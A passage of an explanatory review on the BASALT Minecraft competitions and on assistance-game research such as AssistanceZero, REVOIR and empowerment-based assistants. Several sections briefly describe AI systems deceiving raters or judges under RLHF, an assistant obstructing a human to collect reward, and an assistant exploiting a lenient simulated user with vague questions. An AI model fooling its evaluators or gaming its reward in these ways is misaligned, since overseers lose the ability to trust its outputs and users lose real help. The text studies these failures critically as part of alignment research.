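KAIROS returned with a very different method, combining inverse Q-learning with a reward model trained on people's choices between videos of the agent. The organizers had hoped to see this kind of approach. KAIROS won a research prize but scored −0.36, about the same as the cloning baseline. KABasalt, another prize-winning team that learned from human preferences, scored −0.38.

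The organizers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but they rewarded high scores, and Milani and colleagues observed that entrants can usually find a way to score well without following a competition's intent. Strict rules would have been laborious to enforce, so the organizers relied on extra prizes for interesting research. For future competitions, they recommended a wider range of baselines to show entrants the kinds of methods they wanted. They also recommended asking judges to explain their choices, which had helped them find and remove 417 poor answers.

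### What the hand-written winners show

In 2021, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *BASALT* suggested that hand-written rules might solve tasks this simple but fail on harder ones. One of the organizers bet that such rules "won't suffice either", unless a team put more effort into them than learning from demonstrations would take. Teams that relied heavily on hand-written rules went on to win both competitions.

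KAIROS and GoUp wrote instructions for making a beautiful waterfall, which is easier than writing a reward function that can judge any waterfall. Their success therefore does not show that anyone can write such a function. The engineers already understood the task description, so their agents did not have to learn what it meant. The instructions would be of little use for a new task, and even these teams needed human data to teach their agents to walk and recognize things.

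The wins show that, with the methods and budgets of the time, an engineer's understanding of a task helped more than what an agent could learn from demonstrations. They are weaker evidence about live feedback, because few leading teams tried it, and those that did in 2022 had to train on a single older graphics chip. BASALT is also a less useful test of learning because a team can raise its score by writing better scripts.

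### BEDD and later agents

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released data from the competitions as a lasting benchmark, *BEDD*. It contains 26 million image-action pairs from 13,928 videos (361 hours) of people doing the four tasks. People took about a minute on average to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house. BEDD also includes 3,049 comparisons by 65 human judges, covering 17 players: the top 13 teams from 2022, the cloning baseline, a random agent and the two human experts. Researchers can compare a new agent with these players without paying judges to repeat the existing comparisons.

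The judges also answered detailed questions about each pair of videos, and their answers explain some of the scores. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the humans', but did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. In the cave task, it often reached promising areas and then failed to find the cave, possibly because of a faulty cave detector. No learning-based agent beat the humans on any of the qualities the judges assessed.

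*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested an agent called Mirror in the 11 worlds per task from the 2022 competition. Mirror has a video model, which generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next, and a controller, which works out which keys and mouse movements would make it happen. The researchers trained the video model on 2,946 hours of recorded play and then on the BASALT demonstrations. In the main version, the controller learned over five hours of play by trying to follow the videos and observing what its own actions did, without being shown which keys the human players had pressed. In a second version, it learned from recorded human actions instead.

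| Task | Mirror, own practice | Mirror, human actions | UniTeam | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror nearly matched people at finding caves. The test used 11 worlds, so the difference between Mirror's two versions is probably a single world. Mirror also made waterfalls without any hand-written steps, which Ryu and colleagues believe no earlier agent had done. None of the learned agents they tested completed a pen or a house. These included four Minecraft agents that follow written instructions, but not the large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

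GoUp's 91 percent on houses counts against the organizers' bet, because they had expected house-building to be the hardest task, but Ryu and colleagues judged success by objective criteria. A waterfall counted if the agent poured the water and ended the game with the waterfall in view, regardless of how it looked. The 2022 judges' instructions also covered a house's style, location and any damage to the village. The judges scored GoUp's houses at 1.11, about half the humans' 2.28 and 2.34.

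## AssistanceZero: an assistant trained to help people build in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. Its agent plays Minecraft with a person whose goal it isn't told. The BASALT agents, by contrast, worked alone on tasks whose descriptions their engineers had read.

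### The case against RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can reward deception, because a model that fools raters into thinking its answer is helpful can score better than an honest one. RLHF also usually trains a model to produce the single reply that people rate highest, which discourages it from asking a question first. The researchers make a similar complaint about GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot can't ask what the programmer means, and it predicts her next lines instead of complementing her work.

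In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling her. Asking a question can also be worth the time if it prevents a later mistake. But developers have to calculate the reward during training, and they can't look up a real person's θ. The Berkeley team could calculate the reward exactly because they chose the goals themselves.

### A house that only one player can see

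In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), a human and an assistant build a house in a world 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Each of its 1,100 positions holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can wait, move, place a block or break one. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the world and the human's actions in it. The two can't talk.

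The houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. There are about 10^400 possible goals, but real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so a few blocks reveal much about the rest. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

Both players earn +1 for each correct block that either of them places or breaks, and −1 for each incorrect one. (A block of the wrong type, in a position that does need a block, earns 0.)

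### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

With a fixed human model, finding the best assistant means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), as Shah and his co-authors had shown. Laidlaw's team first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that plays many games and makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but the basic version contributed nothing when the blueprint was hidden.

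Suppose the assistant assigns a 30 percent probability that a position needs a stone block and a 70 percent probability that it should stay empty. Placing the block gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the probability that the block is needed is 80 percent, the average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The assistant should therefore build when this probability is above 50 percent, but early in training it can't distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. Most of its blocks are wrong, and waiting loses no points, so it learns to stop building. The reward is also noisy, because it includes points for the human's blocks and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

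The researchers tried about twenty variants of PPO. The best built 7 percent of the house, while the worst did so much damage that it contributed −14 percent. The best variant received reward only for its own blocks, plus an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw's team warned that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might get more reward by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself.

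### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a game-playing program that chooses moves by tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. This works in chess because the rules determine each new position and who has won, but in MBAG the next state also depends on the human's action, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant can't see.

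A neural network fills in the missing information. From the history of the game so far, it produces four outputs:

- **Policy:** a probability for each action the assistant could take, with better actions getting higher probabilities.
- **Value:** the total discounted reward the players can expect from this point on.
- **Goal:** the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
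- **Next human action:** the probability of each action the human might take.

Each simulation in the search then has four steps.

1. Choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history, Q is the average reward that earlier simulations found for the action, and π is the policy's probability for it. N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c controls how much the search explores. The formula favors actions that have done well so far and promising ones that the search has rarely tried.
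2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities and calculate the new state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. A stone block with an 80 percent chance of being right, in a position that should otherwise be empty, counts as +0.6.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a new history. Use the value output to estimate the reward from there on, and update the averages along the path.

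The program runs 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in live play, and favors the actions it tried most often in them. Because the network updates its goal predictions after each simulated human action, the search can take account of what the assistant will learn later, as Shah's argument requires. But the search doesn't look very far ahead. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, while a game can last 1,500 steps.

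The researchers trained the policy output to match the choices made by the search, the value output to predict the discounted reward that followed, the goal output to predict the true blueprint, and the human-action output to predict what the human model did next. The goal output tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so they also penalized it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a small test, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with this penalty and 18 percent without it, though the margins of error overlap. An assistant without a memory of earlier steps did not help.

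In the main test, AssistanceZero helped a human model that imitated recorded players build houses that the assistant had not seen in training. The assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human model's block actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant reduced them only to 191. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers used its trained policy without search, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

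### Choosing a human model

Training an assistant took about 8 million steps of play, far too many to play with real people. To build models of human players, Laidlaw's team recorded 18 games by five people, who built alone in half of the games and had help in the other half from an experienced player who didn't see the blueprint.

The team compared three kinds of model. Reward-seeking models learned to build the house as efficiently as possible. Imitation models learned to copy the recorded players through behavioral cloning, the method used for the BASALT baseline. The third kind, piKL, used tree search to look for rewarding actions but started from the imitation model's probabilities, so it favored actions that a person might take.

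| Model | Prediction error | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is cross-entropy on recordings of people building alone, and lower is better. The reward-seeking models built far faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a game and made it build too slowly. piKL predicted people's actions almost as well and built at about their speed. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the assistants trained with piKL models did best and those trained with reward-seeking models did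 worst.

The piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so its search never chooses an action in order to teach the assistant, whereas the human in the paperclip example did. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model, the human's best strategy depends on what the assistant currently believes. An assistant trained with piKL may therefore miss some of the signals that a cooperative person would send.

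### Results with simulated and real people

The final assistant trained with piKL. Laidlaw's team compared it with two others based on common ways of training language models. The first, an autocomplete assistant, learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint. The team then produced the second by supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage of RLHF, in which a model imitates examples of good behavior, in this case the experienced player's actions.

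Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Built by assistant (with piKL) | Human model's actions | Helpfulness to real people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
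| Autocomplete | 2% | 240 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. *AssistanceZero*'s project page describes two behaviors that nobody programmed. In one game, the assistant had built the walls one block too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it helped her break the rest. In another, it watched her outline the foundation and then dug out the inside.

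The study is good evidence that an assistant trained with simulated people can help real ones, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat other training methods. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practiced for millions of steps and learned from the true blueprint of every training house. The team did not test RLHF, explaining that people would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and that it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The players couldn't talk, so the study did not test whether the assistant would ask good questions. It also did not test the claim about deception.

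The human model was also fixed, the world was small, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Developers of a general assistant have no comparable collection of everything people might want.

### From houses to conversations

*AssistanceZero* ends with a plan for training language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a task description drawn from a large collection. One language model, perhaps trained on real chats, would play a user who knows the task. Another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice.

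An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from a judge with access to the task. But the assistant could raise its score by fooling the judge, so the plan reduces the incentive to deceive only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar setup at Berkeley, using some computing power from CHAI. They trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users. The simulated user and the judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant did not. In a study, 283 people doing writing tasks compared the trained assistants with each other and with the original model.

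An assistant trained with a language model that had only been told to act like a user won 51 percent of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no clear improvement. One trained with a user model fine-tuned on real conversations won 58 percent. In separate automated tests, using a larger model to play the user helped only if that model had been trained on real conversations. As in MBAG, the assistant's usefulness to real people depended on how closely the human model resembled them.

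A simulated user can also be too helpful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the standard simulated user answered vague questions like "Do you have anything to add?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The assistant learned to ask such questions repeatedly, so the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) also used a simulated user to train an assistant to decide when to ask for clarification. Only the simulated user knew what an ambiguous question meant.

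*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" and concludes that existing algorithms, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Its method, REVOIR, requires no further training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much those answers would improve the result. If acting now is worth 0.6 and acting after an answer is worth 0.9, minus 0.1 for the burden on the user, REVOIR asks the question, because 0.8 is more than 0.6.

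On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences when given examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many of them as REVOIR did. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when they reasoned for longer.

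REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and its test users were simulated. In the cooking tasks, it had to ask all its questions before it started work. Shah's team found that assistance is equivalent to active reward learning under this two-phase restriction, so the cooking tasks did not test the advantage of learning while working.

### A skeptic from CHAI

Lawrence Chan, who began working on assistance games as a CHAI intern in 2017, looked back on them in 2026 and thought they had been too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, the field had settled on RLHF instead.

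Chan's own contribution, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), dealt with people who don't yet know what they like. The human repeatedly suggests one of several options, the assistant chooses that option or a different one, and the human finds out how good the choice was. Chan and his three co-authors proved that an assistant that ignores the human's learning can prevent her from discovering her preferences, with bad results however long the game lasts. He still thinks the idea is right but doubts its practical value, because human learning is hard to model. MBAG avoids this problem by giving the human a blueprint.

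AssistanceZero partly answers Chan's complaint about difficulty, since it handled vastly more goals than earlier methods could. The complaint still applies to language models, because REVOIR needed a new and short-sighted algorithm, and Suh's team trained a model with only 3 billion parameters. Chan is also at least partly right about the theory, since the recent work borrows the setup of a hidden goal and a shared reward but makes little use of the theorems about how the two players should behave.

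### Helping without guessing the goal

Some Berkeley researchers, again including Dragan, have tried to avoid inferring goals altogether. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out that people act inconsistently, change their minds and sometimes don't know their own goals, and that a slightly wrong reward function can lead to serious harm. Their assistant tries to increase the human's empowerment, meaning how much her actions affect what happens next.

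They measure this as the mutual information between her current action and a future state, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a locked door keeps her in the same room whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. If she is equally likely to go left or right and each choice leads to a different room, her empowerment is one bit. An assistant that unlocks the door helps her even if it doesn't know where she wants to go.

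Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, increasing empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average reward. One assumption is that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real goals are not spread this way, since almost nobody building a house wants a random pile of blocks. Myers and colleagues' method beat earlier empowerment methods in simple grid worlds and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

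Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. Their assistant learns to complete code only while the next words are predictable, then leaves the decision to the programmer. In the version they tested on people, the training examples stopped before the combined probability of the suggested text fell below about one in 16. Of 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred it to an untrained assistant that suggested up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the untrained assistant, and deleted less of the accepted text. All the problems came from competitive programming.

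Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, in which the assistant maximizes the human's influence in place of her unknown reward. This makes the assistant easier to train because it doesn't need a collection of goals or people's ratings. But an assistant that never infers the goal cannot tell when a person would give up some options to get what she wants. AssistanceZero could finish a roof because it had inferred which roof the player was building. Neither empowerment paper compared its method with AssistanceZero.
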